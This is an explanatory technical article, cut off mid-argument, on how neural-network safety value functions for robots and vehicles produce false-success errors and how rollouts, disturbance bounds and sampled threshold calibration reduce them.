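# Reducing false-success errors in learned safety value functions after training

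## What a safety value function predicts and how it can be wrong

A safety value function, a tool from control theory, assigns a number to every state of a system. For a car, the state might be its position, heading and speed. A positive number predicts that the car's policy, the rule that picks its next action, will avoid failure from that state onwards, and a negative number predicts that it will not. The size of the number measures the policy's safety margin.

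For small systems, a computer can find the function on a grid of states to within numerical precision. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) puts the practical limit at about five variables, and a model of a robot arm can easily have twenty. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate the function, and these networks get some states wrong. The more serious error is a false success, where the network predicts success but the policy fails. A false failure makes the machine stop when it could have continued. Several methods address false successes after training by checking or correcting the network's predictions.

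### The worst margin along a trajectory

The definition starts from a margin function $h(s)$, which is negative inside the set of failure states and positive outside it. Distance to the nearest obstacle is a common choice. Let a policy $\pi$ start in state $s$ and pass through the states $s_0 = s, s_1, s_2$ and so on. The safety value is the smallest margin it ever has:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\inf_{t\ge 0} h(s_t)$$

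One moment of negative margin makes the whole value negative, however safe the driving is afterwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead adds up rewards over time, so a good stretch can offset a bad one.

Suppose a car is driving toward a wall at 20 metres per second, and its policy brakes at 5 metres per second squared until the car stops. It needs 40 metres to stop. The margin is the distance to the wall, counted as negative past the wall's face. From 50 metres away, the car stops 10 metres short of the wall, so the value is +10. From 30 metres away, the value is −10, even though the current margin is 30. At speed $v$ and distance $d$, the value is $d - v^2/10$, and the boundary between safe and unsafe states is where this equals zero.

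Many papers define the value for the best possible policy instead of a given one. *CrossSafe* (2026) has the standard form, in which $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows when the system takes action $a$:

$$V^*(s)=\sup_{\pi}\inf_{t\ge 0} h(s_t)=\min\{h(s),\ \max_a V^*(f(s,a))\}$$

The right-hand side is a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the value of the next one. For a fixed policy, the maximum drops out, and the value is the smaller of the current margin and the value of the next state $s'$. The sign convention varies between papers, and Hsu and colleagues, among others, use negative values for success. Here, positive values always mean predicted success, and formulas from papers with the opposite convention are rewritten to match.

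Such a function is often used in a safety filter, which lets a task policy control the machine while the value stays above a threshold and otherwise switches to a fallback policy designed only for safety. If the function were exact, the right threshold would be zero. The states above the threshold form the accepted set. When a state in that set is a false success, the filter does not intervene.

### Adding a goal

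A robot can often stay safe by standing still, so many applications also ask it to get somewhere. Let $l(s)$ be a second margin, positive inside the target set and negative outside it. The reach-avoid value is

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\max_{\tau\ge 0}\ \min\Big\{\,l(s_\tau),\ \min_{0\le\kappa\le\tau} h(s_\kappa)\Big\}$$

For each possible arrival time $\tau$, the formula takes the smaller of two numbers: how far inside the target the system is at $\tau$, and its smallest distance from failure up to then. The value is the largest of these results over all $\tau$. It is positive only if the system reaches the target without failing first.

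Suppose the car must come to rest in a loading bay that extends 15 metres from the wall. From 50 metres, it stops 10 metres from the wall and succeeds. From 70 metres, it stops 30 metres from the wall, which is outside the target, so the value is negative even though the car hits nothing. The target has to include being at rest. If it were only a strip of road, a car that crossed the strip at speed and then hit the wall would count as a success, because the definition does not cover what happens after the car reaches the target.

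In reach-avoid problems, "failure" therefore includes never completing the task as well as crashing, so a false success may end in either.

### How a network learns the function

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, applied reinforcement learning to learning safety value functions. Each training step takes a state and the state that followed it, computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation using the network's current estimate for the next state, and moves the network's output for the first state towards the result.

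There is an obstacle to this. The plain equation $V(s)=\min\{h(s),V(s')\}$ has wrong solutions as well as the right one: any constant below every margin satisfies it. Fisac and colleagues added a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which one can read as the chance that the run continues for another step:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\min\{h(s),V(s')\}$$

This version is a contraction, meaning that each application brings any two candidate functions closer together, so repeated updates converge to a single function. That function approaches the true value as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For any smaller $\gamma$ it is too optimistic, because a run that ends early counts as a run that survived. If the margin is +1 until a collision and −1 from then on, the value $n$ steps before the collision is $1-2\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this value is positive 69 or more steps before the collision,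 so an exact solution of the discounted equation labels those doomed states as safe. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues more generally that some recent discounted formulations gain convergence by changing what the value means.

Learning one step at a time can also introduce errors. Each update carries information about a collision back by only one step and relies on an estimate that may be wrong. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, measured the effect on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid that walked on flat ground, crossed rough ground and avoided moving obstacles. With the standard discounted method, the network accepted between 49% and 60% of the states from which the robot went on to fail. Their method instead takes the worst margin over a random number of future steps, with a nominal average of 100, before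 using the network's own estimate. This reduced the share to between 0.2% and 6.5%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to slow one-step learning. Their comparison does not fully separate this from the optimism of discounting, because with a horizon of one step their equation becomes the discounted one, and it did about as badly. The improvement was smaller on a real G1. The network, trained in simulation, accepted 20% of failing states as safe when people pushed the robot and 31% when they threw balls at it, compared with 45% and 72% for the standard method.

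Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, did without reinforcement learning. In continuous time the value for the best policy obeys a differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi equation (strictly a variational inequality):

$$\min\{\partial_t V + H,\ h - V\}=0,\qquad V(s,T)=h(s)$$

Here $T$ is the end of the time horizon, and $H$ is the rate at which the value changes along the motion when the controller acts optimally against a worst-case disturbance, such as wind or a hostile vehicle. DeepReach draws random states and times and trains the network to bring the left-hand side of the equation to zero. It first fits the known values at time $T$, then gradually extends training to earlier times. The network uses sine activations because the equation involves the slopes of $V$, which more common activations represent poorly.

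On a pursuit problem with three state variables, the unsafe set from DeepReach differed from a grid solution by 0.43% in volume. Bansal and Tomlin also solved problems with nine and ten variables, which are too many for grid methods. They acknowledged that the network will inevitably make prediction errors, which makes theoretical safety guarantees hard to give. A small residual at sampled points does not guarantee that the predicted value has the correct sign everywhere. Near the boundary the true value is close to zero, so even a small error can give the prediction the wrong sign. In the car example, a network that is 2 metres too optimistic does no harm at a distance of 80 metres, where the true value is +40. At 39 metres the true value is −1, but the network outputs +1 and the car hits the wall.

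### What discounting guarantees, and what a network loses

For reach-avoid problems the discount can work in the safe direction. Hsu and colleagues wrote the discounted equation, here for the best policy, as

$$V_\gamma(s)=\gamma\min\big\{h(s),\max\{l(s),\max_a V_\gamma(f(s,a))\}\big\}+(1-\gamma)\min\{l(s),h(s)\}$$

With probability $1-\gamma$ the run ends now, and it succeeds only if the system is already in the target and outside the failure set. Stopping before arrival therefore counts as not reaching the target, whereas stopping early in the avoid-only problem counted as survival. The second term can never exceed the value of continuing, so discounting can only lower the value.

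Their theorem follows from this. Let $RA_\gamma$ be the set of states with $V_\gamma\ge 0$ and $RA$ the true reach-avoid set, the states from which some policy reaches the target without failing first. For $\gamma_1\le\gamma_2<1$,

$$RA_{\gamma_1}\subseteq RA_{\gamma_2}\subseteq RA$$

The discounted sets lie inside the true set, so the exact discounted function has no false successes with respect to the best policy, whatever the discount factor. It does have false failures, but these become fewer as $\gamma$ rises. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the discounted sets grow towards the true set, provided that the true set has an interior and the value is nowhere flat along its boundary.

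All of this concerns the exact solution. Hsu and colleagues proved that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, converges to that solution when the states and actions form a finite table and the learner keeps exploring all of them. The proof does not cover deep networks. A deep network is fitted to a limited sample of states with a limited number of updates, and it can overestimate or underestimate the value. Discounting also gives very little protection in practice, because training usually ends with $\gamma$ close to 1 (0.9999 in several of their experiments) to avoid needless false failures. The discount then lowers the value only slightly, and the network's errors need not shrink with it. In their tests, the deep version had false-success rates between 6.6% and 23.3%, whereas the theorem implies that an exact solution would have no false successes.

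### Four outcomes and three denominators

Running the policy from the state, in simulation or on the real machine, shows whether a prediction was right. Such a run is called a rollout. Comparing predictions with rollouts sorts the test cases into four groups. *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy, 2024) provides a good example.

SALT is a system for robots that take requests. A user names a goal, and a reach-avoid network predicts whether the robot's existing policy can reach it safely. If the sign of the predicted value indicates that it can't, the robot searches for the most similar goal that passes this test and proposes that goal. SALT is a safety filter for goals instead of actions. A false success means that the robot agrees to a request and then fails at it.

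Jeong and colleagues tested two simulated tasks. In navigation, a car at constant speed had to pass through a narrow gap to a goal on the far side, and they ran the policy from every point of a grid with a million combinations of state and goal. In manipulation, a Franka Panda arm had to lift a mug or one of two bowls. That problem has 20 state variables, far too many for a grid, so they drew 1,000 starting cases for each of ten random seeds, all near the boundary that the network had learned. False successes made up 1.28% of the tested cases in navigation and 12.64% in manipulation. The full breakdown for manipulation was:

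| Outcome | Network predicts | Policy | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success | success | succeeds | 59.98% |
| False success | success | fails | 12.64% |
| True failure | failure | fails | 14.55% |
| False failure | failure | succeeds | 12.83% |

The 12.64% is a share of all cases, which understates the problem for almost any practical purpose. Someone relying on the filter needs to know the failure rate among accepted cases, which is 12.64 / (59.98 + 12.64), or about 17%. The share of failing cases that the filter accepts is 12.64 / (12.64 + 14.55), or about 46%. Without the filter, the arm would have failed in 27% of these cases, so the network lowered the failure rate among accepted cases from 27% to 17%, but it also rejected nearly 18% of the cases that would have succeeded.

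The share of accepted cases that fail depends on the mix of cases as well as on the network. Suppose only 5% of cases were failing ones, and the network had the same error rates on failing and succeeding cases as in the table. It would still accept 46% of the failing cases, but about 3% of accepted cases would fail.

Published figures use all of these denominators, often under similar names. The 49% to 60% that Chen and colleagues measured is a share of failing states, so it should be compared with SALT's 46% rather than its 12.64%. DeepReach's 0.43% is a percentage of volume that counts errors in both directions.

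A false-success figure also means little without the false-failure figure. Jeong and colleagues compared SALT with a monitor that trains five copies of the policy and stops the robot when they disagree. In manipulation, the monitor had false successes in only 5.26% of cases, against 12.33% for SALT, but it had false failures in a third of all cases. A value network trained on an ordinary sum of rewards erred the other way, with 22.01% false successes. In the navigation comparison, SALT had false successes in 4.38% of all cases, well above the 1.28% from the grid. These made up 7% of the cases it accepted.

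The choice of starting cases matters especially for the manipulation figures. Small errors near the learned boundary can flip the sign of the value, so the error rate over the whole state space would probably be lower. The second comparison casts some doubt on this, because its starts, which the paper describes only as random, produced almost the same rate. Sampling near the boundary also misses states that the network gives a high value but from which the arm fails, and these errors are the hardest to remove by adjusting the threshold.

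### Which policy the prediction is about

A safety value function can correctly predict that a crash is avoidable even when the policy in use will crash. Suppose the car's brakes can manage 8 metres per second squared, but its policy still brakes at 5. From 20 metres per second, the car needs 25 metres to stop with full braking and 40 metres under its policy. At a distance of 30 metres, the value is therefore +5 for the best policy and −10 for the policy in use. A network that had learned the best-policy value perfectly would output +5 even though the car would hit the wall.

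This leads to two kinds of error, which need different tests. Comparing the learned values with an exact solution reveals error against the best policy, and Bansal and Tomlin got their 0.43% this way. Exact solutions are available only when a problem is small enough to solve exactly or special enough to solve by analysis. Rollouts reveal error against the policy in use, and they work for any system that someone can simulate or run. Hsu and colleagues measured the two separately, as approximation error and estimation error. SALT's figures all come from rollouts because its network learns the value of one fixed policy and is not meant to improve on it.

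A false success is an error with respect to the policy in use, because that is the policy the machine will run when it is switched on. A rollout can therefore show that a state is a false success without showing that every policy would fail from that state. Sometimes the remedy is a better policy instead of a more cautious value function.

Jeong and colleagues attributed the weaker manipulation results to the larger state space and the difficulty of grasping. They suggested adjusting the network's output after training to reduce both kinds of mistake, but left this to future work, including in their revised version of March 2025. The simplest such adjustment keeps the network unchanged and raises the threshold above zero until the accepted set contains no sampled failures.

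## Checking a state by simulating the policy from it

If a simulator runs faster than real time, a filter can use rollouts to replace the network's predictions as well as test them, by simulating the policy from the current state and using the outcome instead of the learned value. For the car 39 metres from the wall, the network outputs +1, but a simulated run of the braking policy ends 1 metre past the front of the wall, so the filter rejects the state.

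Hsu and colleagues proposed this check in 2021 for their reach-avoid networks. They treated the network as an "untrusted oracle" that supplies a policy worth trying, without relying on its values.

### False successes in four simulated systems

They first measured how often those values were wrong. Two of their systems were cars that move at constant speed and can only turn left, turn right or go straight. Each car had to reach a small circle without leaving a larger one around it. The cars' turning radii were 0.6 and 0.75 times the radius of the larger circle. Another system was Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which a spacecraft has to reach a target area without touching the terrain or the edges of the screen. The last was a pursuit game between two identical cars, in which the attacker tries to reach a central circle and the defender tries to get within a set distance of the attacker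 first. For this game, Hsu and colleagues ran both cars' learned policies from about 11.4 million starting states.

| System | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with tight turns | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car with wide turns | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Pursuit game | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

The paper does not state whether these are shares of all states or only of some group, such as the failing states, so they can't be compared directly with SALT's 12.64% or 46%. But the errors clearly occurred in small problems too. The cars have only three state variables and an exact solution that follows from geometry, yet the networks still accepted states from which the policy failed.

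### Why simulation brings the rate to zero

Hsu and colleagues then replaced the learned value for the two cars with the outcome of a simulated run, and the false-success rate fell to exactly zero.

This zero follows from the definitions, so it is not really an experimental result. The check runs the policy in the same simulator that determines whether the policy fails, so the prediction and the outcome cannot differ.

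By the same reasoning there should be no false failures, but the paper reports false-failure rates of 4.8% and 2.5% after simulation. These rates must be measured relative to the best possible policy. Simulation corrects the prediction about the learned policy but doesn't change the policy itself. If that policy is poor, the filter will correctly reject many states that a better policy could have handled.

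On a real machine, the zero false-success rate depends on the simulator's accuracy. Suppose the simulator assumes that a car's brakes deliver 5 metres per second squared, but they deliver only 4.5. From 20 metres per second, the real car needs 44.4 metres to stop, while the simulated car needs 40. If braking starts 43 metres from the wall, the simulated car stops with 3 metres to spare, but the real one hits the wall. At that speed, every state between 40 and 44.4 metres from the wall is a false success. A wrong estimate of the car's speed or the wall's position would have a similar effect. Hsu and colleagues expected the false-success rate to stay far below the network's own despite small simulator inaccuracies, which is plausible, but they did not measure it.

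The simulated run also has to be long enough. In a reach-avoid problem, it can stop once the machine reaches the target. If the machine only has to avoid failure, the run has to end in a state where the machine can stay safe indefinitely, as a car can at rest, because 100 steps without a collision do not rule out a collision at step 101.

### Simulating before each action

Hsu and colleagues described how to turn this check into a safety filter. The machine must start in a state from which a simulated run succeeds. At each time step:

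1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The filter simulates that action for one step, then simulates the learned reach-avoid policy from the resulting state onwards.
3. If the simulated run succeeds, the machine carries out the proposed action.
4. If the run fails, the machine takes the reach-avoid policy's action instead.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and needs 40 metres to stop. Its task policy would hold that speed, and the filter checks every half second. At 55 metres from the wall, holding speed until the next check would leave 45 metres, which is enough to stop, so the filter allows it. At 45 metres, holding speed would leave only 35, and the simulated car would crash. The filter therefore brakes at once, and the car stops 5 metres from the wall.

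The filter always has a safe action available because it checked one step earlier that the policy could keep the car safe from the next state. It let the car continue to 45 metres only after a simulated run showed that braking from there would work. If the next proposal fails the check, the car can follow the rest of that run. This argument requires an exact simulator and a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Hsu and colleagues reported no experiment in which the filter supervised a task policy.

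### When an opponent chooses some of the moves

In the pursuit game, the outcome from a given state depends on the defender's policy as well as the attacker's. A simulation therefore has to assume a policy for the defender, and Hsu and colleagues used the one it had learned in training. They then tested whether a different defender could do better.

They sampled 500 states from which the attacker had won its simulated run. From each state, the attacker kept its learned policy while the defender tried 3¹⁰, or 59,049, fixed action sequences. Each sequence divided 50 time steps into ten blocks, and the defender held one of its three actions throughout each block. If the defender's best sequence left the game undecided, a second search continued from where that sequence ended.

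The search showed that the attacker's policy could lose from 33% of the states that had passed the simulation check. The true share may be higher, because a defender that can change its action at every step has more options than the search allowed. Hsu and colleagues also searched from states where the attacker had lost its simulated run, and the search and simulation results differed in only 1.2% of those cases. They attribute these differences to the coarse blocks, which made the defender in the search slightly less agile than the learned one.

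Simulating one opponent is unreliable in one direction only. Let $V^{\pi,\phi}(s)$ be the value from state $s$ when the machine follows policy $\pi$ and the opponent follows $\phi$. The value that matters for safety is the lowest over all opponents, and the simulation uses only one of them, $\hat\phi$:

$$\min_{\phi}V^{\pi,\phi}(s)\ \le\ V^{\pi,\hat\phi}(s)$$

If the machine loses to the simulated opponent, the state is unsafe for the machine's policy, but a win does not prove the state safe because another opponent might still beat the machine. A mediocre machine policy does not create this problem, because if it succeeds, success is possible.

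Hsu and colleagues' examples suggest two reasons why the learned defender failed. It chased the attacker right away, whereas the winning sequence blocked the attacker's path to the target. The winning defender also made odd turns that led to positions the training had rarely covered, where the attacker's network gave poor values. In one case the attacker could apparently have reached the target before the defender got in its way. A defender trained to play well is unlikely to visit such positions, so simulating it would not reveal the weakness.

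### Bounding every disturbance around one simulated run

Engineers model wind, worn tyres and other drivers in the same way, as a disturbance $d$ that an opponent chooses, up to a maximum size $\varepsilon_d$. The next state is then $f(s,a,d)$. Simulating every possible disturbance is impossible, but engineers can simulate a single run without disturbances and calculate how far a disturbed run could stray from it.

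Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, built two such checks. The simpler one uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function's output can change when its input changes. Let $L_s$ be the largest factor by which one time step can stretch the distance between two states, and $L_d$ the largest shift in the next state per unit of disturbance. The check simulates the learned policy from $\bar s_0$ and records the actions and the states $\bar s_1,\bar s_2,\dots$ that follow. If the machine starts within a distance $\varepsilon_s$ of $\bar s_0$ and repeats the recorded actions, then after $t$ steps its distance from the simulated run is at most

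$$\Delta_t=L_s^{\,t}\,\varepsilon_s+L_d\,\varepsilon_d\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}L_s^{\,\tau}$$

The margins $h$ and $l$, which measure distance from failure and depth inside the target, have Lipschitz constants $L_h$ and $L_l$ of their own. The whole neighbourhood of $\bar s_0$ passes if, at some step $t$ within the chosen horizon,

$$l(\bar s_t)-L_l\Delta_t>0\quad\text{and}\quad h(\bar s_\tau)-L_h\Delta_\tau>0\ \text{ for all }\tau\le t$$

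If a state passes the check, the simulated run from it reaches the target and avoids failure on the way, even after subtracting the largest possible deviation. The check does not use the learned value. The network supplies only the policy, and a bad policy makes the check reject more states but does not make it accept wrong ones.

The bound can grow exponentially. With $L_s=1.1$, an initial uncertainty of 0.1 becomes about 0.4 after 15 steps and 1.7 after 30, even without any disturbance. The check may then reject a safe state because the bound is too loose.

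The other check reduces this waste with second-order cone programs, a type of optimisation problem that software can solve reliably. It uses upper and lower bounds on the dynamics, rather than a growing ball, to describe the states that a disturbed run could reach. At each step, it searches that set for the state with the worst margin. The neighbourhood passes if the worst state is acceptable at every step. This check takes longer than the Lipschitz check but can certify more states. For both checks, computation grows only polynomially with the number of state variables.

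Li and colleagues tested the method on two overtaking problems. In a drone race with 12 state variables, one drone had to pass another on the way through a gate while the other drone's acceleration varied unpredictably. In a simulated highway scenario with ten variables, a car had to overtake one vehicle and avoid an oncoming one. The researchers drew starting states from the set that the network accepted and simulated the policy under random disturbances. The policy succeeded from 88.9% of these states in the drone race and 99.2% on the highway. It succeeded every time from states that the cone programs had certified.

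In the drone race, 11% of accepted starts were false successes, and certification removed them all. The method's discounting would not have caused these errors, because it does not change the sign of the exact value. But certified states also tend to be easier. Controllers from two other learning methods improved from 63% to 97% and from 80% to 99.5% in the race when they started from the certified set, even though the certificates did not cover those controllers. On the highway, the other controllers did slightly worse from certified states, so easier starts do not explain the result there. The random disturbances were also milder than the worst case, so the evidence for the worst case is the proof, which holds only if the disturbance bound and the Lipschitz constants are right.

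Both checks ran at 10 Hz, fast enough for use in flight. Li and colleagues also flew the drone race with real Crazyflie drones from 50 certified starting states, and the drone overtook its rival from all 50. They excluded a few flights as outliers because the drone crashed when its batteries were weak or sunlight disrupted the motion-capture cameras. Excluding these crashes is reasonable for a test of the certificate, which assumes working motors and correct position measurements, but someone flying the drone would have to count them. Even without them, 50 successes in 50 independent flights would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence.

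### How much a learned adversary misses

In a single experiment, *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) compared a simulated adversary with a bound on all disturbances. The experiment used a simulated robot car with five state variables on a straight road with obstacles. This state space is just small enough for a grid of 91 million cells, so they could compute the worst possible disturbance as a reference.

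ISAACS trains a safety policy together with a disturbance policy that tries to make it fail. It keeps a ranking of the strongest past versions of each so that the safety policy does not learn to beat only one opponent. The learned disturbance was still weaker than the worst one. Simulations with the learned disturbance labelled as safe 12% of the states from which the safety policy failed against the worst disturbance. This figure is lower than the 33% in the pursuit game, but that does not show that ISAACS had the better adversary, because the 12% is a share of failing states and the 33% was a share of simulated successes.

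Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac therefore used the learned policy for the car but did not rely on the learned disturbance. Before each action, their filter simulates one step of the task policy and then the safety policy, with no disturbance. Around this run it computes a feedback controller that steers the car back towards the simulated path. It then computes a set $R_\tau$ that contains every deviation the disturbance could cause by step $\tau$:

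$$R_{\tau+1}=A_\tau R_\tau\oplus B_\tau D\oplus E_\tau$$

Here $A_\tau$ describes how a deviation evolves under the feedback controller, $B_\tau D$ is the effect of all allowed disturbances $D$, and $E_\tau$ covers the error from treating the motion as linear. The symbol $\oplus$ means adding each element of one set to each element of the other. The filter allows the proposed action if the resulting tube of states stays clear of every obstacle and the controller never needs more steering or braking than the car can provide. Because the controller corrects deviations as they arise, the tube can stay narrower than it would under a fixed list of actions.

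If the starting state passes, the theorem guarantees safety for one step more than the simulated horizon, and each later check that passes renews the guarantee. The guarantee has no time limit only if the tube also ends in a region where the car can remain safe indefinitely.

They tested the filters from 395 starting states while the worst disturbance acted on the car. From each of these states, the task policy alone would have failed and the safety policy could still have saved the car. The test therefore measured whether each filter handed over control in time:

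| Basis of the filter's decision | Runs without failure |
|---|---|
| Sign of the learned value | 94% |
| Simulation with the learned disturbance | 99% |
| Bound on all disturbances, 50 steps ahead | 100% |

Simulating the learned adversary removed most of the failures, and the filter intervened about as rarely as one based on the exact solution. The bound removed the remaining failures but made the filter intervene more often. The 100% result relied on enlarging the disturbance bound by 5% to allow for the linearisation error $E_\tau$, which was not calculated exactly. The proof covers the experiment only if that allowance was large enough.

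A much simpler change worked equally well in this test. When Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac raised the threshold on the learned value from zero to 0.05, the value-based filter also had no failures, and it intervened about as often as the filter with the bound. This change gave no guarantee, and they had to choose the threshold by hand, which they considered difficult to do before a real deployment. They ran all these tests in simulation and reported no computing times.

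### Adversarial simulation on walking robots

A walking robot has far more state variables, and its feet keep making and breaking contact with the ground. Earlier filters for such robots relied on simplified models of the body. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates the full dynamics of a four-legged robot, with 36 state variables. The filter repeatedly simulates the safety policy against a learned adversary and blocks any action that would lead to a safety failure.

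The filter was tested on two real quadrupeds without further training on the robots. People tugged at the robots and had them walk over terrain that the simulator did not model, and the filter worked better than the alternatives tested. But this design has no guarantee against disturbances that the adversary fails to find. For the ISAACS car, a grid solution showed how many failures the adversary missed. A grid solution can't be computed for the quadruped's 36 variables, so tests on the robot can only find individual failures.

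Some later work tries to train a stronger adversary. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, its training converges to a local equilibrium, where neither the safety policy nor the adversary can gain by changing its policy slightly. A completely different strategy might still win, as blocking did against an attacker trained against a chaser. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses MAGICS for a competitive game between robots, with 62 observed variables and 12 action variables. Its filter simulates the worst opponent action that the learned adversary can supply.

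A simulated run can also count as a success too early. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) compares filters for a Unitree Go2 quadruped that has to jump across a gap. In 1,000 simulated trials of each filter, a learned adversary pushed the robot's torso with up to 30 newtons. An ordinary reach-avoid filter often got the robot across but did not require it to stay safe afterwards, so it could still fall during or after landing. A filter that also required a safe landing and continued safety succeeded significantly more often. With this filter, the real robot also crossed the gap, landed and stayed upright.

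Computing time limits how often a robot can run such checks. *Shield-Loco* (2026) describes a filter for the same type of robot that simulates five footsteps ahead, or about 150 steps of the physics simulator. On an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card it replans three times a second, and the simulated runs take up most of the computation. This filter corrects where the robot will place its feet, which can wait a third of a second. The walking policy chooses an action 50 times a second, so a filter that simulates before every action, as Hsu and colleagues proposed, would have to run about 17 times as often.

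More computing does not help if the model leaves out what actually happens. In *LEAP-CBF* (2026), a quadruped had to walk past a small drone. The training model assumed that the drone would keep a constant heading and speed, but in the test it made random turns towards the robot. When the drone turned into its path, the robot collided with it using a filter based on Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, but avoided it using one trained against adversarial forces. A simulator that a robot learns from data is also unreliable in states too unlike that data, so *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) ends a simulated run during training as soon as the simulator predicts such a state.

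## Raising the safety threshold until sampled failures disappear

A filter that simulates the policy before every action needs a fast simulator on board. In *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, Lin and Bansal (2022) instead ran their simulations before deployment and used the outcomes to set a single threshold for the learned value. The filter then only has to evaluate the network and compare its output with the threshold. Their procedure limits the share of accepted states that can still fail, and it finds the threshold automatically, whereas Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac had to choose theirs by hand.

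They developed it for DeepReach, but it works with any learned value function and any policy that a computer can simulate.

### The correction δ

Let $\tilde V(s)$ be the learned value of a state and $V^{\pi}(s)$ the true value for the policy in use. A run that just touches the failure set counts as a failure, so the policy fails whenever $V^{\pi}(s)\le 0$. Lin and Bansal define the correction as

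$$\delta=\max_{s}\{\tilde V(s) : V^{\pi}(s)\le 0\}$$

This is the highest learned value of any state from which the policy fails.

The policy succeeds from every state with a learned value above $\delta$. If it failed from a state $s$ with $\tilde V(s)>\delta$, then $s$ would be among the states over which the maximum is taken, so $\tilde V(s)\le\delta$, a contradiction. The best possible policy does at least as well as the one in use, so every such state also belongs to the true safe set.

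A threshold below $\delta$ would accept the state where the maximum occurs, and the policy fails from there. So if the threshold has to be the same everywhere, $\delta$ gives the largest accepted set that contains no false successes.

In the example of the car that travels at 20 metres per second and needs 40 metres to stop, a network might overestimate the safety margin by 2 metres at every distance. The policy fails from 40 metres or less, and the network's output at 40 metres is +2, so the threshold is $\delta=2$. The filter then accepts the car only when it is more than 40 metres from the wall. The correction rejects no safe states here because the error is the same at every distance.

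The proof holds even if the network is inaccurate, but the accepted set is then smaller. In DeepReach, the network also determines the policy, because the controller always picks the action that increases the learned value fastest. Training errors can therefore raise $\delta$ by giving failing states high values and by making the policy fail from more states.

### How the algorithm finds the threshold

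Finding $\delta$ exactly would mean searching a continuous space for the highest-valued failure, and neither the learned value nor the policy's outcome has a shape that makes this search easy. Lin and Bansal estimate it from random samples:

1. Set the threshold $\hat\delta$ to minus infinity, so that the accepted set is the whole state space.
2. Draw $N$ states at random from the accepted set and simulate the policy from each.
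3. If any runs fail, raise $\hat\delta$ to the highest learned value among their starting states. Go back to step 2 and draw new samples.
4. If no run fails, stop and keep $\hat\delta$.

To sample the accepted set, the computer draws states uniformly from the whole space and keeps those whose learned value is above the threshold. This takes little compute because it only requires evaluating the network.

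The threshold starts at minus infinity, so it can end up below zero when the network is too cautious. The accepted set then grows.

One round is not enough, because the first round's samples are spread over the whole state space. Suppose the failing states this round misses make up 0.1% of the space, and the new accepted set covers a tenth of it. Those states could then make up 1% of the accepted set. Later rounds draw all their samples from the accepted set, so the round that ends the loop tests the same set the filter will use. In practice, Lin and Bansal found that the algorithm stopped after three or four rounds. The user also sets a maximum number of rounds. If the algorithm reaches it without a failure-free round, their guarantee does not apply.

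### How many simulations each round needs

No finite sample can show that every accepted state is safe, so the guarantee has two parameters. The violation rate $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of the accepted set that may be unsafe, and the confidence parameter $\beta$ is the probability that the true share is higher because the random samples were unrepresentative. Lin and Bansal used $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\beta=10^{-16}$.

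They took the sample size from the scenario approach, a method for optimisation problems with infinitely many constraints. It solves the problem with a random selection of the constraints and bounds the share of the others that the solution violates. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a sufficient number of samples for convex problems, which depends on how many variables the optimiser can choose. Here the only such variable is the threshold, and the formula becomes

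$$N\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\beta}+1\Big)$$

The logarithm of $10^{16}$ is 36.84, so $N = 2{,}000\times 37.84$, which rounds up to 75,683. Four rounds take about 303,000 simulated runs.

The number of state variables does not appear in the formula. Lin and Bansal used the same 75,683 samples for a car with three state variables and for a group of vehicles with nine. For the car, they also computed a reference solution on a grid with 101 points per variable, or about a million points in total. A grid with the same resolution for nine variables would need about $10^{18}$ points.

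The required number of samples $N$ also grows fairly slowly with confidence. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.01 to $10^{-16}$ makes $N$ less than seven times as large, whereas a violation rate ten times lower takes ten times as many samples.

A more direct argument shows why a round without failures is strong evidence. Suppose that more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the accepted set fails. Each random state then succeeds with a probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so the probability that all $N$ succeed is below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. To make this at most $\beta$, one needs

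$$(1-\varepsilon)^N\le\beta$$

which gives 36,823 samples for the same $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$. Campi and colleagues' exact condition reduces to this inequality when there is a single variable. The formula that Lin and Bansal used is a simpler but stricter version, so their rounds were about twice as large as necessary.

### Do the earlier rounds spoil the guarantee?

The direct argument applies to one test of a set chosen beforehand. The algorithm may test several sets and stops at the first one that passes, so a bad set has more chances to pass. With only 1,000 samples per round, a set in which just over 0.1% of states fail would pass about 37% of the time. If the algorithm tested up to four such sets, the chance that one would pass is 84%.

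Lin and Bansal's proof relies on the last round drawing independent samples from the final accepted set and leaving the threshold unchanged. But the procedure stops at that round only because its samples contained no failures, and the proof does not account for this selection.

A short additional argument closes the gap. The threshold at the start of a round depends only on earlier rounds, and the new samples are independent of those. Whatever happened before, a set with more than a share $\varepsilon$ of failing states passes the new round with a probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. The probability that this happens in at least one of $M$ rounds is no more than the sum of the probabilities for each round, a rule known as the union bound:

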